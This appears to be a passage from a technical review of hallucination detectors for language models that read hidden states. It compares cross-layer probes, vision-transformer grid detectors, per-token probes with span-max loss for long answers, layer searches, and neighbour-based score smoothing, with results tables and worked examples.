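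A probe can also read a fixed window of layers. The detector in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* reads layers 15 to 23 in both Qwen2.5-7B (54% to 82% depth) and Llama-3.1-8B (47% to 72% depth). A window is easier to get right than a single layer, but the builder still has to decide where to put it.

### Attention between layers

A plain average gives each layer the same weight for every answer. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues let the weights vary from answer to answer. Their method, CLAP, takes each layer's state at the end of the answer and compresses it to 128 numbers. It passes these compressed states as a sequence through one or two small transformer layers, so attention runs between the model's layers instead of between tokens. It then feeds the output to a linear classifier.

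They tested five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA, Natural Questions (another set of factual questions) and StrategyQA, whose yes-no questions require several steps of reasoning. The training data included the model's greedy answer to each question and eight or ten sampled ones. These are the average AUCs on sampled answers to new questions:

| Model | Last layer, linear | Last layer, nonlinear | CLAP |
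|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.888 | 0.890 | 0.899 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.860 | 0.868 | 0.881 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.931 | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.734 | 0.745 | 0.765 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.735 | 0.741 | 0.749 |

CLAP's average AUC is 0.010 higher than the nonlinear probe's on both sampled and greedy answers. Adding sampled answers to the training set made a much larger difference, raising average AUC on sampled answers by 0.066 for CLAP and 0.059 for the linear probe.

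"Fine-grained" in the title refers to distinguishing correct from incorrect answers to the same question. The AUCs don't measure this directly, because they pool answers to all questions.

Suresh and colleagues tested CLAP outside its training domain, on 20 pairs of training and test datasets. For four of the five models, its AUC was 1.3% to 3.6% higher than that of the layer that did best on validation data from the training domain. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the newest model, it was 1.6% lower. These percentages are relative, so a 2% gain on an AUC of 0.60 is only 0.012. CLAP did better than the last layer and a majority vote of all layers for every model. Compared with using whichever layer's probe was most confident about a given answer, it did better for three models and worse for two.

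Attention between layers also probably doesn't explain the benefit of combining them. Suresh and colleagues joined the states of all layers into one long vector and trained a linear classifier on it. With Llama-7B on TriviaQA, this classifier scored 0.831, and CLAP, which uses attention between layers, scored 0.820. Both detectors scored about 0.57 when trained on TriviaQA and tested on questions about cities. Taking the entry-by-entry maximum across layers did much worse, scoring 0.774 on TriviaQA and 0.509 on the city questions.

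Lee and colleagues reran CLAP on their own data. Its average AUC of 0.928 was above the last layer's 0.918 but well below the best single layer's 0.952. CLAP was designed for answers that the model writes itself, so this test may understate its performance, but CLAP also had a small lead over the last layer in the original tests.

*Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (Preiß, 2025) also learned how much weight to give each layer. Preiß tried 130 designs and found two that beat earlier probes on average, but they did not transfer well from one benchmark to another. Learned weights may reduce the problem of transfer to new domains, but they don't seem to solve it.

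### The whole grid as an image

The best combination of layer and token can differ between models. In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) found that the best combination for Mistral-7B-Instruct on the Movies dataset was layer 14 and the first token of the answer. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that combination scored about 0.07 below each model's best.

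The ACT-ViT detector treats the answer's whole grid of hidden states, arranged by layer and token, as an image. Each cell is a pixel with thousands of colour channels instead of three. ACT-ViT shrinks the grid to 8 layers by 100 tokens by taking the maximum of each entry across the cells it merges, and compresses each state with a linear map specific to the language model. A vision transformer, a type of network developed for images, then divides the grid into patches and combines them using attention.

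The table gives average AUCs for the three models. The single-cell probe uses validation data to choose its layer and token:

| Dataset | Best single cell | Plain network on the grid | ACT-ViT, one dataset | ACT-ViT, all datasets and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.827 | 0.809 | 0.862 | 0.870 |
| HotpotQA | 0.801 | 0.798 | 0.843 | 0.849 |
| HotpotQA with source text | 0.708 | 0.658 | 0.707 | 0.736 |
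| Movies | 0.839 | 0.782 | 0.855 | 0.865 |
| IMDB | 0.950 | 0.913 | 0.953 | 0.958 |

Reading more of the grid is not enough on its own to beat a single-cell probe. The plain network reads the same shrunken grid as ACT-ViT but did worse than a single-cell probe in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. For a model with states of 4,096 numbers, even the shrunken grid contains 3.3 million numbers per answer, which makes overfitting easy. ACT-ViT beat the single-cell probe in 11 combinations when trained on one dataset and one model at a time, and in 14 when trained on all datasets and models together. Its average lead was 0.019 in the first case and 0.031 in the second.

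Much of this lead may come from reaching the right token rather than from combining layers. The single-cell probe was limited to the first three and last three tokens of the answer, and the exact answer tokens often lie between them. On TriviaQA with Mistral-7B-Instruct, ACT-ViT had an AUC of 0.843 after training on everything, while Orgad and colleagues' ordinary probe had 0.85 at the last exact answer token. These figures are only roughly comparable because the two studies may have filtered their answers differently. But ACT-ViT doesn't need an extraction model to locate the exact answer.

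ACT-ViT doesn't need fine detail across layers either. When the grid was shrunk to 4 layers by 20 tokens, it still had an AUC of 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on HotpotQA, compared with 0.81 for the single layer-token cell.

To adapt ACT-ViT to a new language model, Bar-Shalom and colleagues reused the vision transformer trained on other models and trained only the linear map. This was enough to beat the single-cell probe in 13 of 15 combinations. Adapting to a new dataset also took few labels. With Mistral-7B-Instruct on HotpotQA, ACT-ViT adapted with 1,000 labelled answers outperformed a single-cell probe trained on 10,000.

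## Scoring every token in long answers

One score per answer is enough for a trivia question, but a biography can contain fifty names, dates and places, and its reader needs to know which ones the model made up. Obeso and colleagues built their probe for this case. It scores every token as the model generates the answer.

### Labels for names, dates and citations

To collect long answers full of checkable details, Obeso and colleagues started from LongFact, a set of 2,280 factual prompts. They added LongFact++, which is ten times larger and covers specialised topics, famous people, research literature and landmark court cases. Five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters were instructed to include as many names, numbers, dates and places as possible in their answers. Goodfire later reused these prompts with its own labels.

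Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer and searched the web for evidence on each one. It labelled each entity as supported, not supported or impossible to verify, and the last two labels counted as hallucinated. The labels apply to entities rather than whole claims because an entity occupies specific tokens, while rewriting an answer as a list of claims loses the link between each claim and its original tokens.

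The labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50. In a larger check, Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 errors into 100 passages based on Wikipedia. Claude found 729 of them (81%) and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Every error it missed was in an entity that it never picked out for labelling. The test data probably omits such errors too, in which case the published recall covers only the errors that Claude picked out.

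The false flags also limit the AUC a probe can reach. Suppose that 40% of the entities in a test are false, and that Claude flags all of these plus a random 16% of the true ones. About a fifth of the hallucination labels would then be wrong, and even a perfect detector would have an AUC of only about 0.90. Claude's mistakes are probably not random, though. A probe trained on Claude's labels can learn to repeat those mistakes, such as flagging true facts because they are obscure, and this would raise its AUC on the test.

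### One layer and a score for every token

Obeso and colleagues apply a linear probe to every token's hidden state at a single layer. To choose the layer, they multiply the model's number of layers by 0.95 and round down. This gives layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 26 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

An entity's score is the highest score of any token in it, a rule called span-max. This partly suits a live monitor because the maximum cannot fall as new tokens arrive, so an entity that has crossed the threshold stays flagged. But the monitor can clear an entity only after its last token.

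Training needs a label for every token. Tokens in a hallucinated entity are labeled 1. Tokens in a supported entity are labeled 0, as are background tokens, which are outside any entity. Background tokens are numerous and mostly easy to classify, so a probe could reduce its average loss a lot by giving low scores to words like "the", without learning to tell real names from invented ones.

To prevent this, Obeso and colleagues multiply the loss on entity tokens by ten. In a 1,000-token answer with 40 entities of five tokens each, entity tokens make up 20% of the text but 71% of the total loss weight. The weighting also reduces the effect of errors that Claude missed. An invented date that Claude overlooked counts as background, so the probe is penalized only a tenth as much for flagging it as for flagging a supported date.

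### From every token to the highest one

When every token of a false entity gets the label 1, some of those tokens may come before the error. Suppose a model writes "born in 2002" about someone born in 1995, and Claude marks the whole phrase as false. Only the year is wrong, but "born" and "in" also get the label 1. The hidden states at those two tokens cannot reflect the year that follows, and the model could have written the same words before the correct year.

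The loss therefore has two parts:

loss = (1 − ω) × token-wise loss + ω × span-max loss

The token-wise loss sums the binary cross-entropy over all tokens, weighting entity tokens tenfold. The span-max loss compares only the highest token score in each entity with the entity's label. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1.

Suppose that "born in 2002" consists of three tokens and that the probe gives them scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90. Without the tenfold weight, the losses (−ln p for a label of 1, −ln(1 − p) for a label of 0) are these:

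| | "born" | "in" | "2002" | Token-wise loss | Span-max loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | | |
| Loss if the phrase is false | 3.00 | 2.30 | 0.105 | 5.40 | 0.105 |
| Loss if the phrase is true | 0.05 | 0.105 | 2.30 | 2.46 | 2.30 |

If the phrase is false, a user would want these scores, which are low on the harmless words and high on the year. The span-max loss is only 0.105, so training on it barely changes the probe. The token-wise loss is 5.40, and 98% of it comes from "born" and "in", so training on it raises the scores of those two words.

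But "born in" also comes before correct years, and there its target is 0. If the probe cannot tell the two cases apart at those words, the score with the lowest average cross-entropy is the share of such phrases that are false, for instance 0.4 if 40% are. The token-wise loss thus trains the probe to give middling scores to words that contain no error. An earlier version of the paper, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities* (2025), describes this as diluting the signal. The state at "in" may still reflect the model's uncertainty about the year it is about to write. The span-max loss allows the probe to use that information but does not force it to.

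If the phrase is true, the two losses are close (2.46 and 2.30), and both mainly push down the score of "2002". Once that score is no longer the highest, the span-max loss lowers whichever score is, so over many training steps it keeps the scores of all tokens in a supported entity low.

Starting with the span-max loss alone would be risky because, before the probe has learned anything, any token in a false entity could have the highest score. If that token were "born", the span-max loss would raise its score further and provide no training signal for the year. The token-wise loss gives every token a target, which makes early training more stable.

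In the published formula, both parts of the loss push an entity's highest-scoring token in the same direction, with strengths in the ratio 10(1 − ω) to ω. The span-max part is stronger only when ω exceeds 10/11 (about 0.91), which is the last eleventh of training if ω rises at a steady rate. Code that averages each part over its tokens or spans, instead of summing, would shift this point.

Once ω reaches 1, the loss no longer includes background tokens, because the span-max part covers only annotated entities. A high score on an ordinary word between two names is then not penalised. The probe's earlier training may keep such scores low, but a live monitor needs them to stay low.

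Obeso and colleagues do not compare their loss with a purely token-wise one, or the tenfold weight with other weights. They justify span-max by the argument above and by Orgad and colleagues' finding that the signal is strongest at the words that state the answer.

### Results on long answers

The training set for the main experiments contained about 22,000 long answers from the five models and 3,000 short answers to TriviaQA questions. The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B on new prompts. HealthBench consists of medical questions, none of which the probe saw in training. The first three columns of results give AUCs, and the last gives recall at 10% false positives:

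| Test set | Semantic entropy | Token entropy | Linear probe | Linear probe, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.867 | 0.645 |
| LongFact++ | 0.676 | 0.739 | 0.894 | 0.697 |
| HealthBench | 0.604 | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.648 |
| TriviaQA | 0.810 | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.859 |

On LongFact, the probe's AUC was 0.153 higher than semantic entropy's, and semantic entropy caught only 39% of hallucinated entities at the same false alarm rate. Also training small add-on weights inside the language model raised the probe's AUC to 0.905.

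Obeso and colleagues computed semantic entropy for an entity in a long answer by cutting the answer off just before the entity and having the model continue it ten times. This may work poorly because long text often allows many correct continuations. After "She worked in", a model might write "Paris", "a hospital" or "the 1960s", and all three could be true. A trivia question usually has only one right answer, so differing answers are better evidence that the model doesn't know.

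On short answers, the model's output probabilities were much more competitive with the probes. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, token entropy had an AUC of 0.938, against 0.918 for the linear probe. All the TriviaQA figures are probably higher than they would be on ordinary questions, because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right or wrong in all five attempts. The figures are therefore not comparable with those from studies that kept the borderline cases.

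A probe can be useful with far fewer than 25,000 training answers. Linear probes for Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B, each trained on 2,000 long answers from the model it probes, had AUCs of 0.820 to 0.848 on LongFact. The Llama-3.1-8B probe performed about equally well on dates, people, organisations and the other common entity types.

Probes also work on text generated by a different model. Obeso and colleagues used each model's probe, in the version with add-on weights, to score answers from the other four models. The AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUC on the model's own answers. When a model processes another model's text, its hidden states cannot contain the uncertainty of the model that generated it. The probe must therefore rely on something the processing model computes itself, perhaps how well a name or date fits the information stored in the model about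 the subject. This makes it plausible that much of the signal comes from the entity's own tokens, and not only from the tokens before it.

### Training on short answers

Fact-checking the 22,000 long answers with Claude cost about $0.70 each, or roughly $15,000 in total. Short answers are cheaper to label because they need only a comparison with a reference answer, so Obeso and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on short answers would work on long ones.

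Probes trained on short answers did not fully transfer to long ones. On LongFact answers from Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes trained only on TriviaQA had AUCs about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers. Training on more short answers helped, but the gap remained at every training set size. Probes trained only on long answers had AUCs on TriviaQA within 0.05 of those of probes trained on short answers.

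Obeso and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in the data. The tests scored only entities, so false alarms on ordinary words in long answers cannot explain the gap. One likely cause is that the selection of TriviaQA questions left the short-trained probe with no borderline cases to learn from. Another is that a trivia answer contains one labelled entity soon after the question, whereas an entity in the eighth paragraph of a biography follows hundreds of tokens of the model's own text, some of it already false.

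This result also limits what builders can conclude from the layer sweeps in other studies, most of which used short answers or single statements. If a probe's weights carry over poorly from short answers to long ones, the best layer may also differ between them. The transfer experiment doesn't settle this, because Obeso and colleagues kept the probe at the same layer throughout.

### Why 95% depth?

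Obeso and colleagues don't explain why they chose 95% depth, and they report no layer sweep. Their probe at layer 76 of Llama-3.3-70B had an AUC of 0.867, which shows that a late layer can work well on long answers. A probe at a middle layer, such as layer 50, might have done better or worse.

One possible reason is the add-on weights, which sit in all the layers before the probe. A probe at layer 76 leaves about 75 layers to adapt, but one in the middle leaves only about 40. That would favour a late layer for the version with add-on weights, and the same setting may simply have been reused for the linear probe.

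Obeso and colleagues may also have stopped short of the final layer because a probe there can change the model's own answers. This happened when they trained the add-on weights with little constraint. Asked who refereed a rugby match, Llama-3.3-70B still gave a wrong name but added that it could not confirm the name. They saw such changes only with the probe on the last layer. Neither consideration applies to a builder who trains a linear probe and leaves the model unchanged.

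Layer searches on long answers are rare, partly because the answers contain so many tokens. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) calls a full search on answers of more than 1,000 tokens computationally demanding, and instead chooses layers using LongFact answers of at most 256 tokens. In three models, a probe on the last token did best at layers 30, 12 and 48. The third model is apparently Llama-3.3-70B, which would put its best layer at 60% depth.

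This is only weak evidence against 95%. The probe judged whole answers rather than single entities, and hallucinated answers were scarce. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only 35 of the 981 training answers from Llama-3.3-70B were labeled hallucinated. If they were similarly rare among the shorter answers, one layer could easily have scored best by chance.

Comparing layers need not take much work for linear probes that score every token. The language model stays unchanged, so a builder can attach a separate probe to each layer and train them all during the same pass through the text. Labelling the entities takes the most work, and that work is the same for one layer as for 80.

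### A follow-up that searched for the layer

*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) replaced the linear probe with a small neural network and trained it on long answers with the same kind of entity labels. Liang and Wang also put the probe at 95% depth by default, because earlier work had found rich information about meaning and entities in medium to high layers. Unlike Obeso and colleagues, they then searched for a better layer.

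Their method, Bayesian optimisation, searches for the peak of a curve using only a few measurements. They trained probes at three random layers and measured recall at 10% false positives on validation data. They then fitted a smooth curve through the results, with a margin of uncertainty that widens away from the layers already tested. Next, they tested the layer with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far. After five of these rounds, they had tested at most eight layers.

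For Llama-3.1-8B, the selected layer was 22 of 32, or 69% depth, well below the default of layer 30. For Qwen2.5-7B, Liang and Wang report layer 29, although the model has only 28 layers. If they counted the embedding layer as layer 1, this is the final layer. The Llama layer is therefore earlier than the default and the Qwen layer later. Liang and Wang conclude that middle-to-high layers are best, but this fits only the Llama model well. Qwen models also peaked later than Llama models of similar size in the sweeps on prompts, so the difference may be real.

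Liang and Wang plot recall against the layer but do not state how much higher recall is at layer 22 than at layer 30, so a builder cannot tell whether moving the probe is worthwhile. Their search also subtracted a penalty from recall for disturbing the language model. In their formula, this penalty is larger at layers where true and hallucinated content are easier to separate. A probe on an unchanged model disturbs nothing, so the penalty can only bias the search against good layers.

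They also prove that this kind of search eventually finds the best layer. But the proof uses a different rule for picking the next layer than their algorithm does, and it holds only as the number of trials grows without limit. With 32 layers, testing every one would be more reliable.

Replacing the linear probe with a neural network had a modest effect on long answers. These are the recalls at 10% false positives for probes on Qwen2.5-7B:

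| Test set | Text written by | Linear probe | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.689 | 0.702 |
| LongFact, augmented | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.610 | 0.640 |
| HealthBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.735 | 0.770 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.173 | 0.689 |

On the three sets of long answers, the network gains 0.013 to 0.035 over the linear probe. The gain on TriviaQA is much larger, but mostly because the linear probe does unusually poorly there, which conflicts with Obeso and colleagues' finding that linear probes transfer well from long answers to short ones. The recalls count single tokens instead of entities, so they are not comparable with those of Obeso and colleagues. Liang and Wang also report AUCs, but in every row the AUC and the accuracy are identical to four decimal places. These are different measures, so at least one column must be wrong.

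The follow-up comes close to testing the span-max loss. One part of its loss scores each span by a weighted average in which the highest-scoring tokens count most. Removing that part lowered AUC by only 0.013 but recall by 0.171. If this result holds up, training on spans matters mainly when false alarms must be rare, as they normally must be for a monitor. The loss had three other parts, though, so the effect could differ in Obeso and colleagues' simpler loss.

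### Missing boundaries and long spans

When Obeso and colleagues tested their probe on long answers, they took the maximum score within each span that Claude had marked. A live monitor doesn't have these marked spans. It receives a score for every token, including background tokens, and needs a rule for which high scores to group together and which to ignore. The published AUCs for long answers exclude background tokens, so a probe could flag every tenth background token without lowering its AUC.

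Two other experiments did include every token. On the mathematics problems, each solution's score was the highest score of any of its tokens, and the linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B still did about as well as on LongFact. In a trial with short factual questions, the system withheld its answer as soon as any token scored above 0.5. This raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on the questions it attempted from 28% to 50%, but lost about half of its correct answers. Neither result shows how many ordinary words the probe would flag in a long biography.

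Taking the maximum also causes more false alarms on long spans than on short ones. In Llama-3.1-8B's answers to LongFact++ prompts, the median span was 5 tokens long, and 10% of spans had at least 13. If each token of a correct span had an independent 2% chance of crossing the threshold, the probe would wrongly flag 9.6% of 5-token spans and 23% of 13-token ones. Correlation between neighbouring scores would shrink this difference, as would training with the span-max loss, which pushes down the score of every token in a supported entity. Still, a probe with an average false positive rate of 10% could have a much lower rate on spans that contain only a year and a much higher one on full citations.

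Length can also inflate the AUC. Obeso and colleagues found that unusually long spans often arise when Claude cannot trace an error to a single name or date and marks a whole clause instead. One example is "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", where the academy is real but the election may not have happened. If false spans tend to be longer than true ones, their maximum scores will tend to be higher even when the token scores contain no information.

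In an extreme case, every false span would have 13 tokens, every true span would have 5, and all the scores would be random. If we compare one span of each kind, the highest of the 18 scores is equally likely to be at any of the 18 tokens. The false span would therefore contain the highest score 13 times out of 18, for an AUC of 0.72.

The actual difference in length is probably much smaller than that. Length also can't explain most of the probe's lead over token entropy, because Obeso and colleagues scored each span by its maximum token score for both methods, and token entropy reached only 0.712 on LongFact. But they break down the AUC only by entity type, not by span length. An AUC for span length alone would show how much of the result comes from this effect.

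If a builder knows where each span begins and ends, a stricter threshold for longer spans can correct the imbalance. If tokens were independent, keeping false alarms at 10% per span would mean allowing each token a 2.1% chance of crossing the threshold in a 5-token span but only 0.8% in a 13-token one. Measuring the thresholds on correct spans of each length would be safer than assuming independence.

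When span boundaries aren't given, the detector has to find where each span begins and ends. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) does this with a detector that labels each token as the start of a hallucinated span, the continuation of one, or safe.

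## Smoothing scores across neighbouring tokens in source-based answers

Many systems ask the model to answer only from a document they provide. A hallucination is then anything the document doesn't support, even if it is true, and it is often a phrase rather than a name. For instance, given only a restaurant's name and price range, a model may add that the restaurant is "located by the riverside". Such a phrase covers several consecutive tokens, so a high score on one token is evidence that the tokens beside it are hallucinated too. Smoothing therefore adjusts each token's score using the scores of its neighbours.

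### An early probe for every token

In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) trained probes to label each token in three kinds of text from Llama-2-13B: summaries of news articles, conversational replies that should draw on a given sentence, and restaurant descriptions based on a list of attributes. Three annotators marked the smallest stretches that would have to change for the text to fit its source. A token counted as hallucinated if at least two annotators marked it.

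CH-Wang and colleagues trained one probe after the attention part and another after the feed-forward part of each of the model's 40 layers, 80 in all. The linear probe uses only the current token's state. The attention-pooling probe uses a weighted average of the states of all the answer's tokens so far. The ensemble uses logistic regression to combine the scores of all 80 probes of one kind.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged text that is really hallucinated) and recall, with partial credit for partly covered spans. The single-layer probes use the layer that did best on validation data:

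| Detector | News summaries | Conversation | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing at the best rate | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Linear, one layer | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Attention pooling, one layer | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Linear, ensemble | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Attention pooling, ensemble | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Human expert | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.56 |

Attention pooling and the ensemble each add at most 0.02, so a linear probe on one well-chosen layer performs almost as well. The conversation column is hard to interpret because guessing scores 0.75. The annotators marked a whole reply as hallucinated if it contained only an opinion, which made many spans long and easy to match by guessing.

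Attention-pooling probes that judge whole answers generally improved up to layers 10 to 20 (25% to 50% depth) and then declined. On news summaries, however, F1 rose again from layer 30 and peaked at layer 40, the last layer.

CH-Wang and colleagues also report that probes reach 95% of their peak F1 as early as layer 4. This figure makes early layers look better than they are, because guessing also gets a high F1. On conversation, the best single layer scored 0.93 for whole answers and guessing scored 0.79. A layer with 95% of the peak would score 0.88, about two thirds of the way from guessing to the peak.

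The probes transferred poorly between tasks. One trained on news summaries had an F1 of 0.06 on restaurant descriptions, apparently because it flagged almost nothing. Changing the model that reads the text mattered much less. Probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B detected hallucinations in the 13B model's answers about equally well.

### How long hallucinated phrases last

RAGTruth is a collection of 17,790 source-based answers from six language models, in which people marked the hallucinated passages. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, converted these marks into a label for each word and counted 13,277 hallucinated spans. The spans have a median length of 5 words and a mean of 9.4. About 10% are a single word, and 9% are longer than 20 words.

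After a hallucinated word, the next word is hallucinated with probability 0.902. After a faithful word, the probability is 0.006. If these probabilities held at every step, the average span would last

1 + 0.902 + 0.902² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.902) = 10.2 words

which is close to the measured mean. The median would be 7 instead of 5, so real spans are more uneven than this simple chain implies, with more short ones.

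A smoothing model can use only neighbouring pairs of labels without losing much. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) tested models in which each label depends on the previous two, three and then four labels. Each added label improved the fit by less than 0.35%.

Itkin also calculated that knowing the previous word's label removes 76% of the uncertainty about the current one, and knowing the labels on both sides removes 91%. Those figures assume the true labels, but a detector has noisy scores for the neighbouring words, so it can recover only part of this information.

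### How CORTEX scores a token

*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) combines a probe with explicit smoothing. It assumes that the source document affects the hidden states of supported words more than those of invented ones. The method runs an open model over the finished answer twice, once after the question and the source and once after the question alone. This model need not be the one that generated the answer.

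For each answer token i, CORTEX takes the state at the last layer in both readings and subtracts one from the other:

Δhᵢ = hᵢ (with source) − hᵢ (without source)

A small difference does not always mean that the token lacks support. Suppose an answer correctly copies "opened in 1998" from the source and later says that the shop was 20 years old in 2018. The later words depend on "1998", which is in the answer itself by then, so removing the source may change their states very little. CORTEX therefore computes a second vector:

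cᵢ = Δhᵢ − Σ aᵢⱼ Δhⱼ, summed over the earlier answer tokens j

Here aᵢⱼ is the attention from token i to token j. The sum estimates how much of the source's influence arrived through earlier parts of the answer. A small neural network takes Δhᵢ and cᵢ as input and outputs a raw score sᵢ between 0 and 1.

Furumai and colleagues used the last layer in all three models they tested and did not report a layer sweep. The choice is a little surprising because the model uses the last layer's state at a token to predict the next token, so the difference between the two readings at that layer should largely reflect how the source changes that prediction. But the subtraction also removes whatever the two readings share, including much of the information about the token itself. Using the last layer may therefore hurt this method less than it would an ordinary probe.

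### How smoothing changes the scores

The smoothing step considers every possible way of labelling the answer's tokens as faithful or hallucinated. It gives each labelling a weight, which is a product of two kinds of factor:

- For each token, sᵢ if the labelling calls it hallucinated and 1 − sᵢ if not.
- For each pair of neighbours, p if their labels are equal and 1 − p if they differ.

A token's smoothed score is the total weight of the labellings in which that token is hallucinated, divided by the total weight of all labellings. The standard forward-backward algorithm computes this without listing every labelling.

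With p = 0.993, the value Furumai and colleagues use for scoring tokens, each change of label divides the weight by 0.993/0.007, or about 142. A separate hallucinated span in the middle of an answer needs two changes, one at each end, so the raw scores have to outweigh a factor of about 20,000. The table shows what happens to a run of tokens with raw scores of 0.9 when all the tokens around it score 0.1:

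| Tokens in the run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest smoothed score, p = 0.993 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Highest smoothed score, p = 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

At p = 0.993, the model treats runs of up to four high scores as noise. By the same arithmetic, it fills in gaps of up to four low scores between two long hallucinated passages. Furumai and colleagues show an example in which smoothing merges separate fragments into one wide span.

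A value of 0.993 implies that hallucinated runs average 143 tokens, far longer than those in RAGTruth. This value may work because the raw scores overstate the evidence. Furumai and colleagues gave hallucinated tokens more weight during training because they are rare, which inflates the scores. If 5% of tokens are hallucinated, a score of 0.9 from such a classifier would correspond to a real probability of only about 0.32. Neighbouring scores also tend to share the same errors, but the smoothing model treats them as independent evidence.

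CORTEX judges whether an answer contains any hallucination by taking the highest smoothed score of any token, using a weaker p of 0.93. At that setting, three high scores in a row are enough to flag the answer.

### Accuracy with and without smoothing

Furumai and colleagues tested CORTEX on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, with 4,530 answers for training and 900 for testing. They also smoothed the scores of Azaria and Mitchell's probe, adapted to score every token, and of RAGLens, a detector that breaks hidden states into many features and selects those related to hallucination.

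The table gives averages over Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, so guessing scores only about 0.05 here:

| Detector | Average precision, raw | Smoothed | AUC, raw | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | 0.403 | 0.498 | 0.884 | 0.920 |
| RAGLens | 0.436 | 0.517 | 0.897 | 0.928 |
| CORTEX | 0.513 | 0.570 | 0.908 | 0.930 |

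Smoothing improved every detector with every model, and it helped the weaker detectors most. An ordinary probe with smoothing had a higher AUC than CORTEX without it, and nearly the same average precision. If token scores are already available, smoothing is therefore worth trying before adding a second pass over the text. The exact strength hardly matters, since results barely changed between p = 0.993 and p = 0.997.

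With Qwen3-8B, average precision rose from 0.418 for the ordinary probe to 0.473 for Δh alone, 0.534 with c added and 0.594 with smoothing. Each step added about 0.06, although the first may also involve a change of layer.

Smoothing also raised CORTEX's average precision on a second dataset, HalluRAG, from 0.714 to 0.750. But HalluRAG's labels cover whole sentences, and Furumai and colleagues marked every token of a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated. This favours smoothing because neighbouring tokens within a sentence always have the same label.

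Even on RAGTruth, measures that count tokens favour smoothing, because long spans contain most of the hallucinated tokens. By Itkin's counts, spans of one to five words make up 51% of all spans but contain at most 23% of hallucinated words, and single-word spans contain only about 1%. A detector could therefore miss every wrong date with almost no drop in average precision. Taking the maximum within the span, as Obeso and colleagues do, is safer for invented names and years.

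The AUCs near 0.9 conflict with a test in which Itkin found almost no signal in hidden states on RAGTruth. Linear probes that read four layers had AUCs of 0.543 on answers from Llama-2-7B and 0.574 on answers from Mistral-7B. Itkin also tested each of the Llama model's 32 layers separately, and the best had an AUC of only 0.527.

Differences in how the answers were grouped could explain part of the conflict. Furumai and colleagues pooled answers from several models, so a probe could score well partly by recognising the style of the models that hallucinate more. Itkin tested each model's answers separately and included summaries and data-to-text answers, which are harder. These differences probably don't explain a drop almost to chance, though, because CH-Wang and colleagues' linear probes worked well on answers from a single model. A problem in how Itkin extracted the states or matched them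 to words seems more likely than the signal being absent from them.

### Whether smoothing has to wait for later tokens

CORTEX's smoothing needs the finished answer, because each smoothed score depends on the tokens after it as well as those before. A live monitor could keep only the forward half of the calculation. If πᵢ₋₁ is the current estimate that the previous token was hallucinated, the update for the next token is

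b = p πᵢ₋₁ + (1 − p)(1 − πᵢ₋₁)

πᵢ = sᵢ b / (sᵢ b + (1 − sᵢ)(1 − b))

The first line allows for a change of label, and the second adds the evidence from the new token. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) uses this kind of forward filter to monitor reasoning as a model writes it, and reserves forward-backward smoothing for analysis afterwards.

In the example with raw scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and p = 0.993, the forward estimate is 0.07 at the first token of the run, 0.41 at the second and 0.86 at the third. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would raise the alarm two tokens late. If the run then ended, two-way smoothing would lower the third token's score to 0.05, but the user would already have seen the warning. Forward smoothing reacts sooner than two-way smoothing because it accounts for only one change of label.

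Furumai and colleagues do not test a forward-only version. The nearest evidence comes from Itkin, who trained small recurrent networks on 33 features per word, such as overlap with the source and word probabilities from a separate model. Reading forwards gave an AUC of 0.802, reading backwards 0.817 and reading both ways 0.840. A per-word linear classifier on the same features scored 0.730, so reading forwards gave about two thirds of the improvement from reading both ways. The forward result may be too high, because some of the features describe the whole sentence and so include later words.

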